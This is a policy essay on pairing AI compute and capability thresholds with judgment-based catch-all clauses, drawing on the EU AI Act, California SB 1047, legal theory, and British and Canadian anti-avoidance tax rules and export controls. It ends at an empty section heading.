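# Bright-line AI thresholds combined with judgment-based catch-all clauses

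## What is a bright line with a catch-all clause, and why would anyone combine the two?

Laws and company policies on artificial intelligence often have to identify which AI models need special precautions. Many use a bright-line rule, a requirement whose trigger people can check without using judgment. Some add a catch-all clause, also called a residual clause, which is a vaguer provision for cases the bright-line rule misses.

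The European Union's AI Act is a prominent example of combining the two. Under Article 51, reproduced on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may also designate a model below that figure if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. In recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, the legislators wrote that these individual decisions are meant "to complement this system" of thresholds. The EU's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

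### Rules, standards and a speed limit

The catch-all clause is a standard, a requirement whose content someone decides by judgment when applying it. Standards typically use words like "reasonable" or "severe". *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, by Winter and Bullock, uses an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer: "Speed Limit 55" is a rule, and "drive safely" is a standard. The limit exists to make people drive safely. But a driver doing 60 on a dry, empty road breaks it without endangering anyone, so the rule is overinclusive, meaning it covers cases that its purpose does not. A driver doing 50 in thick fog obeys it and may kill somebody, so the rule is also underinclusive, because it misses cases that its purpose covers. Changing the number doesn't help much, since a limit of 45 would catch the driver in the fog but also many more harmless drivers.

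Legislators accept these errors because rules are easy to follow and enforce. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which calls standards "principles", points out that a driver under a speed limit knows in advance what the law permits, and that checking is mostly mechanical. If the law instead required people to "drive at a reasonable speed", someone would have to decide case by case what that meant.

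The same certainty lets people know exactly how far they can go. They can then meet the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, which is called letter compliance or creative compliance. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then built a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a full circle. Winter and Bullock recount that the weapon was legal because an object is not "in orbit" until it has gone once round the Earth. They also describe how Nvidia responded after the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The company modified its A100 and H100 chips to fit within the limits and sold the modified versions there.

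### Counting operations

The most common bright line in AI law is an amount of training compute. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) defines this as the total number of operations required to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. People often confuse it with FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply six operations by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and by the number of tokens (fragments of training text). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European line, while training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the line.

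Regulators use compute as a proxy for capability, because researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute that goes into a model and how well it performs. Capability is in turn a proxy for risk, because a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it behaves unexpectedly. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that definitions built on nested proxies like these are especially likely to stop serving their purpose.

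Both links can fail. In *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) dispute the link between capability and risk, arguing that small models can do harm when people deploy them in sensitive settings. The link between compute and capability weakens over time, since better algorithms get the same performance out of fewer operations. Developers may also weaken it on purpose. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine several ways a developer could stay under a line and keep most of the capability. One is to use an existing model to help build a new one, for example by training the new model on the older one's outputs, which they estimate can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. Another is to shift compute from training to inference, the computation a model performs when it answers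 a request. On their figures, using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is optimal usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of threshold regimes, finds that none of them attaches an obligation to inference.

Heim is more confident than Pistillo and Villalobos that the measure resists evasion. He argues that a developer who cuts compute will generally end up with a weaker and so less risky model. As he notes, this holds for a given architecture and algorithm. Their views conflict less than they seem to, because the techniques that worry Pistillo and Villalobos change how much capability each operation yields.

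Compute has an advantage over other measures because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. It is also a single number that a cloud provider could in principle confirm without seeing the developer's secrets. So far, though, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the jurisdictions it compares all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Even supporters mostly want the number to prompt an inquiry rather than settle it. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, call it a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, think that compute thresholds may work best as a cheap first screen, if policymakers use them at all. If the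 number is only a screen, somebody has to make a second decision, which needs its own test.

### Naming the dangerous ability

The other kind of trigger, a capability threshold, is based on what a model can do rather than on compute. It describes a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Such thresholds are central to many safety frameworks, the policies developers publish on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic and OpenAI published early frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also relies on these frameworks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), each developer must describe in its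 framework who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance on risk.

A capability threshold is less of a bright line than a compute threshold. One example is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a phrase from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Company frameworks use similar language. The wording is precise about the kind of danger but vague about the degree, so two competent evaluators could test the same model and disagree about "substantially". A list of capability thresholds still works like a rule in one respect, because it doesn't cover dangers that nobody put on it.

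### Five ways of joining the two

The simplest hybrid is a threshold with an alternative test. In May 2024 the California Senate passed a version of Senate Bill 1047 that covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model of 2024. The drafters added the second test so that better algorithms would not make the first one obsolete.

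Drafters can also make the threshold a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that follows from a fact unless the affected party proves otherwise. A developer whose model is above the EU's line may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument, as the accounting firm EY (2025) explains.

When the rule is a list, the vague part is a residual category. Executive Order 14110 applied to models that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health, "such as by" easing access to weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. The words "such as" keep the list open, so a fourth danger would also count if it were serious enough.

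Anti-avoidance clauses are most common in tax law, where they let the authorities disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to escape a rule. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a measure with a similar purpose for AI. They report that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on selected data, brings a statistically significant gain of about 2% once it uses 14.4% as much compute as the original training. They therefore recommend that American regulators add fine-tuning compute to the total whenever it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. But this is another fixed threshold, which a developer could avoid by stopping at 14%.

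Finally, a legislature can give someone the power to update the rule. The Commission has this power over the 10^25 figure and may also add benchmarks. An update moves the line for everybody, but it does nothing about a model that slips under the old line before the change. Updates can also fail to keep up with technology. From 1991 the United States controlled exports of any computer that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second, and the Clinton administration raised the figure to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and, after several more changes, 85,000 million in 2000. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no value of the number would have worked. Bommasani and colleagues draw the lesson for AI that whoever holds the power should be able to replace the metric as well as the value.

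### Which way the clause cuts, and who applies it

These hybrids differ in two respects that matter more than their form. The first is whether the clause widens or narrows the rule. A widening clause can only add to the cases or duties the rule covers, while a narrowing clause can release someone from what the rule would require. Senate Bill 1047 changed from one to the other on its way through the legislature. The May 2024 version covered models that were over the compute line *or* had equivalent performance. The final version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, dropped the performance test and covered models that were over the compute line *and* cost more than $100 million to train. At first the cost test would have made no difference, because 10^26 operations already cost more than that. But compute gets cheaper, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that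 models well over the line might later have fallen outside the law because they cost too little to train.

A catch-all clause that narrows a bright line can damage the rule more than one that widens it. Someone who abuses a narrowing clause can escape the bright line, whereas the bright line still applies even if everyone ignores a widening clause. The EU has both kinds, since designation widens its threshold and rebuttal narrows it.

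Catch-all clauses also differ in who applies them, which can be the regulated party or an outsider such as a regulator, a court or an independent auditor. In the final California bill, the cost of training was to be "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so the developer would have made the first assessment of a fact that decided whether the law applied. Under the AI Act, an outsider decides on designation. Bommasani and colleagues warn against leaving coverage to the regulated party alone. They cite earlier AI policy in New York, where firms decided for themselves whether they were in scope. The result was what researchers call widespread "null compliance", in which few firms visibly complied and outsiders could not easily tell which firms should have. Some arrangements combine the two approaches by letting a developer judge first and an outsider overrule it.

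### Two opposed expectations

There are good reasons to expect a catch-all clause to stop people from obeying only the letter of the bright line, but also good reasons to expect it to give the decision back to the party the rule was meant to bind.

People who expect the combination to work argue that rules alone are too weak. *Can we rely on law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that any scheme covering large numbers of developers needs guidance set in advance to be predictable and tolerable, but that people can always game such guidance. Adding a catch-all seems to preserve predictability while discouraging gaming. Most developers are nowhere near the line and can still rely on the number. But a developer who trims a model to 9 × 10^24 operations to stay under the line can no longer be sure that this will work, and so has less reason to do it.

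Those who expect the opposite point out that a vague word means little until somebody interprets it. Schuett and colleagues observe that standards leave the first interpretation to the regulated firms and shift some responsibility onto them, which can create gaps in accountability. A firm deciding whether its own model is "severe" enough to need costly safeguards has an obvious interest in saying no. If a regulator interprets the clause instead, it may know less about the model than the firm does, and firms may reasonably complain of arbitrary treatment.

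Schuett and colleagues recommend that frontier AI regulation begin mainly with broad principles, but only if regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply. They assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, that regulators have limited expertise, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them. Anyone who doubts the last assumption has reason to put more weight on the bright line. The catch-all is more worrying if close monitoring seems unlikely to happen.

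## Why should a catch-all deter someone who obeys only the letter?

Most of the theory behind these hybrids comes from legal scholars thinking about taxes, contracts and traffic. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards.

Timing matters because somebody has to work out which conduct to forbid. Lawmakers who write a rule do this once, and everyone else looks up the answer. Under a standard, each person who wants to comply has to guess what a court will say, and the court has to work it out again in every case. A rule therefore takes more work to write but less to apply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule takes 100 hours to write and 1 hour to apply each time, while a standard takes 10 hours to write and 4 hours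 to apply. The rule takes less work overall once there are more than 30 cases. Lawmakers should therefore write rules for conduct that is common and varies little, and use standards for conduct that is rare or varied.

Kaplow's argument leads almost directly to combining rules with standards. Lawmakers can write a rule for ordinary cases and leave the unusual ones to a standard, so they don't spend money describing cases that may never arise. Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how simple the law is. A legislature can write a rule with forty exceptions, and a court can apply a standard crudely. The speed limit's errors come from its simplicity, so a long enough rule could in principle remove them.

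But the law itself can affect how often something happens. The tax scholar David Weisbach builds on this in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). A simple tax rule will produce the wrong result for some unusual transaction, which does little harm while the transaction is rare. Once an adviser notices that the wrong result saves tax, though, clients will want the transaction, and it will stop being rare. A legislature that relies on rules alone then has to write another rule, and another for whatever advisers find next. An anti-avoidance clause, or anti-abuse standard, keeps such transactions rare, so the legislature can keep its simple rule despite the flaw. On this argument, the standard can be worth having even if the tax authority seldom invokes it.

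Anti-abuse standards in tax are usually widening clauses that only the government can use. If an American company buys back stock from its shareholders, the government may argue that the purchase was "really" a dividend, but a company that paid a dividend can't normally argue later that it was really a buyback.

### Can more rules mean less certainty?

Braithwaite's *Rules and principles* (2002) disputes that detailed rules make the law certain, and so challenges the obvious objection that adding a standard to them leaves people unsure what the law requires. According to the summary in Feldman and Smith's *Behavioral Equity* (2013), too many specific rules leave people feeling less certain about the law as a whole, which harms the law in the long run. Each rule may be clear on its own, but someone with a complicated business has to know how hundreds of them interact, and every new one gives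 a clever adviser more to exploit. The argument is strongest where the conduct is complicated, keeps changing and involves a lot of money, and has little force for simple rules such as speed limits.

Braithwaite's remedy is to let principles override rules. The detailed rules then show how the principle normally applies, and someone who follows them all but defeats the principle has still broken the law. But if the principle always prevails, a firm that has broken a rule may argue that it honoured the principle, so the override can also narrow what the law prohibits. A drafter who wants the override only to widen the prohibition has to say so in the text.

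The Australian government tried to turn a similar idea into a way of drafting tax law. Pinder (2005), in *The coherent principles approach to tax law design*, argues that law written as principles can be simpler, more flexible and more certain than detailed "black-letter" law. Pinder worked in the part of the Treasury that was developing this method. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* is more cautious, describing anti-abuse provisions as notoriously hard to apply, especially in common-law countries with long and detailed tax statutes, but still arguably essential. Where taxpayers assess themselves, the system depends on their belief that it is fair, and they may lose that belief if avoidance goes unanswered. If so, such a provision also affects people who would never have looked for a loophole.

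### A second layer of law

English law had a version of this arrangement centuries before modern tax codes. *Equity as Meta-Law* traces it to the Court of Chancery, where people who could not get justice in the ordinary courts petitioned the Lord Chancellor. The Chancellor did not change the law, but could forbid a particular person to take unfair advantage of it. Suppose a creditor accepted payment and promised not to sue, but the debtor never obtained the formal cancellation of the debt. An ordinary court would still enforce the debt, but the Chancellor could order the creditor not to collect it. Lawyers call this body of law equity.

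Smith thinks of equity as law about law, and compares it to a machine's temperature control. The control monitors the machine and adjusts it, while the machine runs without reference to the control. Similarly, ordinary law can stay simple and general because equity deals with people who exploit that simplicity. Weisbach reaches a similar conclusion about tax, but Smith applies the idea to much of private law.

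The second layer targets opportunism, which Smith defines as undesirable behaviour that lawmakers cannot define, detect and deter in advance at a reasonable cost. It is often technically legal, and it usually harms other people more than it benefits the opportunist. Fraud is easier to handle because lawmakers can define it beforehand and set a penalty heavy enough to make up for the many undetected cases. But evaders can use a list of forbidden evasions to see exactly which gaps remain. "Plugging nine out of ten holes is sometimes no better than plugging none," Smith writes. Plugging most of them can still help if the remaining gaps are expensive to use, because fewer people will use them. But AI developers have several ways to reduce training compute while keeping capability, and a regulator who blocked one might only push developers towards the next.

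Smith distrusts vague standards in general, and regards an open-ended command to do the right thing, backed by a judge's power to rewrite contracts and statutes, as the most threatening response to opportunism. In the seventeenth century the jurist John Selden complained that equity varied with each Chancellor's conscience, as if the unit of length were the Chancellor's own foot. In Smith's account, a set of triggers keeps equity within bounds. A court starts its more searching inquiry only when it sees a fairly concrete sign of trouble, such as bad faith, the breach of a clear custom, or hardship far out of proportion to the right that someone is enforcing.

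In one of Smith's examples, someone buys a nearly worthless plot beside an accidental nuisance purely to threaten the neighbour with a court order. People who move next to an existing nuisance can normally still complain about it, but Smith thinks the court should refuse the order here, so that the buyer has nothing to bargain with. Always allowing newcomers to complain would reward this buyer, but never allowing it would let landowners acquire a right to be a nuisance just by arriving first.

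Ayotte, Friedman and Smith (2023) build a formal economic model of this idea in *A Safety Valve Model of Equity as Anti-opportunism*. Simple, imperfect law gives the best possible outcome in their model when there are no opportunists, but a more flexible regime can do better when there are some. The people the flexible regime protects can also abuse it, so in the model it is often better to use it only against those who seem sufficiently likely to be opportunists.

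That advice fits AI only in part. A developer that rearranges its training purely to stay under a compute threshold looks much like the buyer of the worthless plot. Another developer might fall below the same threshold honestly, because it has better algorithms, yet its model may be just as dangerous. A clause triggered by bad faith would miss the second developer, so a regulator who wants to reach both needs a clause that depends on what the model can do. Such a clause gives honest developers less of the protection that Smith's triggers provide.

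### Do vague words frighten the right people?

In the standard economic account, vague laws deter because working out what they permit takes effort, and people who dislike risk keep well clear of anything that might be forbidden. The burden should fall hardest on loophole-seekers, who need to know exactly what the law allows. Feldman and Smith use psychology and behavioural economics to question this account. They argue that many people who get round a law do so without fully intending to or even noticing. These people want a particular answer, and a vague word lets them reach it honestly, or at least feel that they have. For them, vagueness may reduce compliance.

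A vague catch-all can also have a benefit that the standard account leaves out. Very specific instructions may crowd out people's own wish to behave well, so that they do only what is on the list. Vaguer instructions, particularly those in moral language, may lead some people to do more than the minimum.

Feldman and Smith therefore recommend different mixtures of specific rules and discretion for people with different motives. People who want to evade the law should get specific rules in advance and a warning that courts will later review their behaviour with some discretion. People who mean well should have discretion at the start, and specific rules afterwards to restrain self-serving interpretation. Where the harm from extra evasion would outweigh the benefit of better behaviour, as in much of taxation, they mostly prefer narrower rules.

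This conflicts less than it seems to with Weisbach, who wants standards in tax law in particular, because different people interpret the standard first in each case. Feldman and Smith describe self-deception in people interpreting their own duties, whereas Weisbach's anti-abuse standard is a tool for the tax authority. An AI company may well employ both people who are looking for a gap and people who sincerely believe that their model is safe. A vague clause that the company applies to itself would do little to restrain either group.

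### Lists with an open end

Some hybrids begin with a list instead of a number. In *Catalogs*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2015) call these catalogs and consider them a third kind of law, alongside rules and standards. A catalog lists specific items with something in common, then adds a residual category for others of the same sort.

The main example is a ban on leaving "an unattended dog, cat, or another pet" in a parked car. Someone who leaves a dog in a car cannot escape the ban by showing that it was reasonable in the circumstances, because judges have no power to excuse the cases the ban names. Rabbits and hamsters may count as other pets. An alligator does not, even if its owner is fond of it, because dogs and cats are ordinary household animals. A court must decide as a matter of fact which animals people usually keep as pets, without considering whether protecting alligators would be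 a good idea.

Lawyers call the underlying principle *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind". *Fun with Reverse Ejusdem Generis* (Wexler, 2019) explains that when a statute has a list followed by a catch-all phrase, the phrase covers only things of the same kind as those listed. An English court reasoned this way in 1596 about a statute that listed several ways of giving up property and then added "any other means". The judge limited those words because the list would have been pointless if they covered everything.

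Under American bankruptcy law, debtors cannot shed debts that arise from fraud, embezzlement, larceny or "defalcation while acting in a fiduciary capacity". Taken literally, defalcation could mean any failure to meet an obligation. Parchomovsky and Stein recount how the Supreme Court, in *Bullock v. BankChampaign* (2013), limited the term to conduct as blameworthy as the other items on the list.

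Parchomovsky and Stein argue that catalogs give people certainty with less effort than a complete set of rules and less unpredictability than a standard. They may be right about the certainty, but the alligator example shows its drawback. They assume the ban is meant to prevent cruelty to animals, and an alligator in a hot car presumably suffers too. Because the catch-all clause extends the list only to things that resemble the listed items, it can miss something that does the same harm without resembling them.

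AI lists have this weakness too. If a list names weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and models that evade human control, followed by "and similar risks", someone has to decide what these dangers have in common. It could be large numbers of deaths, speed or irreversible damage. Mass manipulation of voters would fall outside the first description but might fall within the third. In *The Association Game*, Ziemnick (2025) reports that interpreters have trouble finding a common theme and supporting it from the surrounding text, and that some scholars think judges can use the search to bring in their own policy preferences. Ziemnick proposes that interpreters begin by stating the association clearly. Drafters can spare them the search by writing the theme into the law. Executive Order 14110 partly did this by giving a general test of "serious risk" before its examples.

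### What avoidance is worth

None of this shows how strong the deterrent is, but a small calculation with invented numbers helps. Suppose a developer is about to train a model above a compute threshold and can restructure the project to come in below it. Let B be what the developer gains by escaping the duties that apply above the threshold, and k the cost of restructuring. A catch-all clause allows a regulator to impose the duties anyway, which it does with probability p. The developer then also suffers a loss D, such as a fine.

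If nobody applies the clause, the developer is ahead by B − k. If the regulator applies it, the developer has to carry the duties after all, has wasted k, and pays D as well. Compared with simply accepting the duties, restructuring is therefore worth

(1 − p)B − k − pD,

which is the same as B − k − p(B + D). Avoidance pays on average whenever

p < (B − k) / (B + D).

If B is 10, k is 1 and D is 20, the limit is 9/30, or 0.30, so a developer who expects the regulator to step in less than 30% of the time will avoid the duties. Without the extra cost D, the limit rises to 9/10, and avoidance is worthwhile unless the developer expects the regulator to step in at least 90% of the time. The limit is higher because a developer who gets caught loses only k, the small cost of trying, compared with complying from the start.

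Even the 90% figure makes the clause look more effective than it is, because it assumes that the regulator acts early enough to take away the whole benefit of avoidance. AI models go out of date quickly, and a regulator may need months to notice one and make a decision. If the developer has already gained half of B by then, it loses only the other half plus D if caught, and the limit becomes (B − k) / (B/2 + D).

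| Extra cost of being caught (D) | Avoidance pays if p is below, when the regulator acts at once | Avoidance pays if p is below, when the regulator acts halfway through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | no limit: it always pays |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 80 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

In the top right-hand case, the developer comes out ahead even if the regulator is certain to act, because it keeps 5 and has spent only 1. So a clause that only imposes the duties from that point on is a weak deterrent, and it may not deter at all if the regulator is slow. A fine makes the delay matter much less. An order to withdraw the model until the developer meets the duties would have a similar effect, since lost sales are also part of D.

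Second, if the developer itself decides whether the clause applies, a developer that cares only about money will decide that it doesn't. Then p is close to zero, so avoidance is worth about 9 however large D is.

Outside checks can raise p. Suppose an auditor reviews one in four of these decisions and overturns half of the wrong ones it sees. Then p is 0.125, and D would have to be at least 62 to make avoidance unprofitable, about six times what avoiding the duties is worth. If auditors review only one in ten, D would have to be at least 170. A legislature that lets developers judge their own cases therefore needs frequent checks or very large penalties.

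### What the calculation leaves out

High penalties may fail to deter because officials may hesitate to apply them. In the table, raising D from 20 to 80 lowers the limit from 0.30 to 0.10. But if officials would apply the milder clause with probability 0.35 and the harsher one with probability only 0.08, only the milder clause would deter this developer, because 0.08 is below even the lower limit.

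The calculation also leaves out developers who were not trying to avoid the rule. Suppose twenty developers have models below the line for ordinary reasons, and the regulator has a 5% chance of wrongly applying the clause to each. With B at 10 and D at 20, a mistake costs a developer 30, so each faces an expected loss of 1.5 and the twenty together face 30. A developer who expected to earn less than 1.5 from its model might not build it. Economists call this a chilling effect, and Feldman and Smith describe the usual trade-off as between punishing loophole-seekers and chilling legitimate behaviour.

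Smith's triggers could reduce this burden. If D applies only to developers who set out to avoid the duties, a mistaken decision costs an honest developer 10, and the total expected loss falls to 10. But purpose is hard to prove. If the regulator can prove it in only half of the cases where it applies the clause to a real avoider, the expected extra cost falls from 20 to 10 and the limit rises from 0.30 to 0.45. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many honest developers are near the line and how much damage an avoider's model could do, and nobody has reliable figures for either.

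Reputation can help a clause that carries no formal penalty. If a developer caught by a regulator lost 15 because customers, employees and officials thought worse of it, the limit would drop from 0.90 to 0.36 without any fine. Reputation helps less when developers apply the clause themselves, since outsiders often can't tell that there was anything to decide. Even then, p may be above zero, because some developers take their commitments seriously and employees may object or leave.

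Real developers won't know p, and they may have no sensible way to estimate how a new regulator will read a clause it has never used. A cautious company might then stay well away from the line, so the clause could deter it far more than the arithmetic suggests. An optimistic company might assume that the regulator would agree with it, and the same clause could hardly deter it at all.

Finally, restructuring may cost nothing. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train saves money by using less compute, so k is negative, and it would make the change even without a threshold. Nobody should want to deter this. The regulator only needs the power to bring the model under the rules, and duties that apply from then on are enough. The extra cost D should fall on developers who changed their plans to escape the threshold.

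## Have catch-all clauses worked in tax, accounting and export control?

How well a catch-all clause deters people depends on how often officials will apply it and how severe the consequences are when they do. No AI regulator has a record of either yet, but tax authorities do.

In December 2010 the British government asked a tax barrister, Graham Aaronson, to study whether the country needed a general anti-avoidance rule, a single clause against avoidance that covers many taxes. Aaronson's group recommended a narrow version aimed only at abusive schemes, according to the UK's tax authority, HMRC (2020). Parliament enacted it in Part 5 of the *Finance Act 2013* (2013).

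### How the British rule works

HMRC first looks for a tax advantage, which under the Act can be a smaller bill, a repayment or just a later payment date. It then considers whether the advantage was the main purpose of the arrangements, or one of the main purposes. Many ordinary decisions meet that test. For example, people often pay into a pension partly for the tax relief.

Under the next test, arrangements are abusive if entering into them or carrying them out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the "double reasonableness" test. Anyone applying it must consider whether the results fit the policy behind the tax provisions, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the provisions. Clifford Chance's *The draft GAAR* (2012) explains that the drafters intended the test to be hard to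 meet. A judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must still let it stand if somebody else could reasonably take the opposite view. The Act also treats consistency with a well-established practice that HMRC had accepted at the time as a sign that the arrangements are not abusive.

HMRC officials can't apply the rule on their own. Avoidance specialists and senior officers review a case before anyone raises the rule with the taxpayer, according to HMRC guidance (2021). If the dispute continues, HMRC refers it to an independent panel. The panel's opinion is advisory, but HMRC cannot make a final adjustment or impose a penalty under the rule until the panel has given one (Tax Journal, *GAAR advisory panel publishes new opinions*, 2017). HMRC may then make any adjustment that is "just and reasonable", even if it creates a tax bill where the specific provisions would produce none. The taxpayer can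 appeal, and the court or tribunal must take the panel's opinion into account.

Under the same guidance, taxpayers must first apply the rule to themselves and correct their own returns, even if HMRC has sent no notice and the panel has never considered the scheme. Somebody who has paid for an avoidance scheme is unlikely to do that, so in practice the rule depends on HMRC to apply it.

At first, a taxpayer who lost a GAAR case only had to give up the tax advantage. In 2016 Parliament added a penalty of up to 60% of the tax that HMRC recovers (Ross Martin, *More GAAR Advisory Panel opinions in HMRC's favour*). Suppose a scheme saves £100,000 in tax and the promoter charges £10,000. Ignoring interest, the scheme is financially worth trying without a penalty if the chance of losing is below 90%. With the full penalty, that chance must be below about 56%.

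### Twenty opinions to one

The rule covers arrangements made from 17 July 2013, but the panel did not publish its first opinion until August 2017. Mishcon de Reya's *GAAR Advisory Panel supports HMRC in its first published opinion* (2017) describes the scheme, in which an employer bought gold bullion for two key employees. The panel called the scheme's steps "abnormal and contrived". In similar schemes that Tax Journal describes, employers rewarded staff with gold, and the staff took on an obligation to pay money to an employee trust at a future date.

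After that HMRC kept winning. Ross Martin's *GAAR opinions disguised remuneration using bonds and gilts* counted twelve opinions in less than two years, all for HMRC. Stein's *First GAAR Advisory Panel Decision in Taxpayer's Favour* (2022) counted twenty for HMRC and none for taxpayers before the first published opinion in a taxpayer's favour. There may also be unpublished opinions, since HMRC's *Tax avoidance* (2017) explains that HMRC publishes an opinion only if it can keep the taxpayer anonymous.

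A record of twenty to one is weak evidence of deterrence. HMRC chooses which cases to send to the panel, and a test this hard to meet gives it reason to send only extreme ones. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) found that at least 80% of the 19 opinions it had seen concerned contrived ways of paying employees. Schemes that nobody sold because of the rule would show deterrence, but they never reach the panel. In *Tax panel's opinion reinforces anti-avoidance regime*, Goodall (2017) thought it was too early to tell whether the rule deterred anyone. By then, HMRC had added 18 entries to its public warnings about schemes since the rule took effect, so promoters had not given up.

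Critics expected the rule to be too lenient. Tax Research UK's *The general anti-abuse rule is a step in the right direction* (2013) complained that it deliberately did nothing about Google or Amazon, whose tax arrangements had angered the public. The same organisation's *The new general anti-abuse rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) objected that the panel's members came from tax firms and the tax departments of big businesses, and would probably tolerate more avoidance than the public does. The panel's later opinions don't support the fear that it would side with taxpayers in the cases it saw. But they don't resolve the complaint about Google and Amazon, because a clause that exempts anything a reasonable person might defend will rarely affect large companies with respectable advisers.

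### Canada leaves it to the judges

Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule since 1988, in section 245 of its Income Tax Act. Canada has no independent panel that the government must consult, so disputes go to the courts. In *Canada Trustco* (2005), the Supreme Court said judges must decide whether there was a tax benefit, whether the taxpayer arranged the transaction mainly to get it, and whether the result defeats the object, spirit and purpose of the provisions the taxpayer relied on.

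In *Deans Knight* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada applied the catch-all rule to a bright-line test. A Canadian company can normally set old losses against later profits, but it loses much of that right if somebody acquires control of it, which generally means enough votes to elect a majority of the board. Deans Knight had about C$90 million of unused losses and other deductions, and little prospect of using them. An investor agreed to terms that would give it only 35% of the votes but most of the equity, along with contractual powers over what the company did next. The company then raised money for a new business and set the old deductions against its income. The court accepted that nobody had acquired legal control, but ruled against the company by seven to one because the investor had obtained the equivalent of control.

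Of the six cases on the rule that the Supreme Court decided between 2005 and 2023, the government won four and taxpayers won two. In *Alta Energy* (2021), a majority let a Luxembourg company keep a treaty exemption because it thought the company had used the treaty as the two governments had agreed. Six cases are too few to infer much about avoidance in general, especially since only the hardest ones reach that court. But the government's wins show that judges will sometimes enforce the purpose of a numerical rule against someone who has carefully obeyed its wording.

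Canada strengthened the rule in 2024. It now applies if the tax benefit was one of the main purposes of a transaction, even if it was not the primary one, and Parliament added a penalty of 25% of the benefit. Both countries began with a clause that mostly just removed the tax advantage, and later decided that this wasn't enough.

### Goods that are not on the list

Export controls begin with lists. The European Union's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and the American Commerce Control List both describe many items by exact technical specifications. A machine tool slightly less accurate than the listed kind is not covered, although it might be good enough for a weapons programme. Western governments added catch-all clauses in the early 1990s, when it became clear how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its weapons programmes.

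Export-control catch-alls depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. Under Article 4 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the national authority has told it that the item may be intended for a forbidden use. These uses include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and some military uses in countries under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

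American law puts more of the decision on the exporter. A company that knows its unlisted product is going to certain weapons programmes must get a licence, even if no official has told it to. "Knowledge" includes awareness that the product is very likely going there, and officials can infer it from a company's deliberate refusal to look. The Commerce Department can also tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular product or destination now needs a licence, which gives that company a bright-line rule to follow.

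In August 2022 the US government informed Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. Two months later the government published limits on chip exports, and Nvidia modified the chips to meet them. Officials tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new ones. In April 2025 the government informed Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, because buyers might use it in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. In July it said the government had assured it that it would grant licences.

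The letter covered the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with every published threshold. Officials could restrict it without first writing a new general rule, but by then Nvidia had been selling it in China for about a year. The government also reversed its decision within three months, which would have been somewhat harder if the restriction had been a published threshold.

Individual cases like this don't show how many exporters turn down suspicious orders because of the catch-all. The number of refused licences doesn't measure this either, because a highly effective clause might result in very few applications to refuse.

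### Seventy-five per cent or "the major part"

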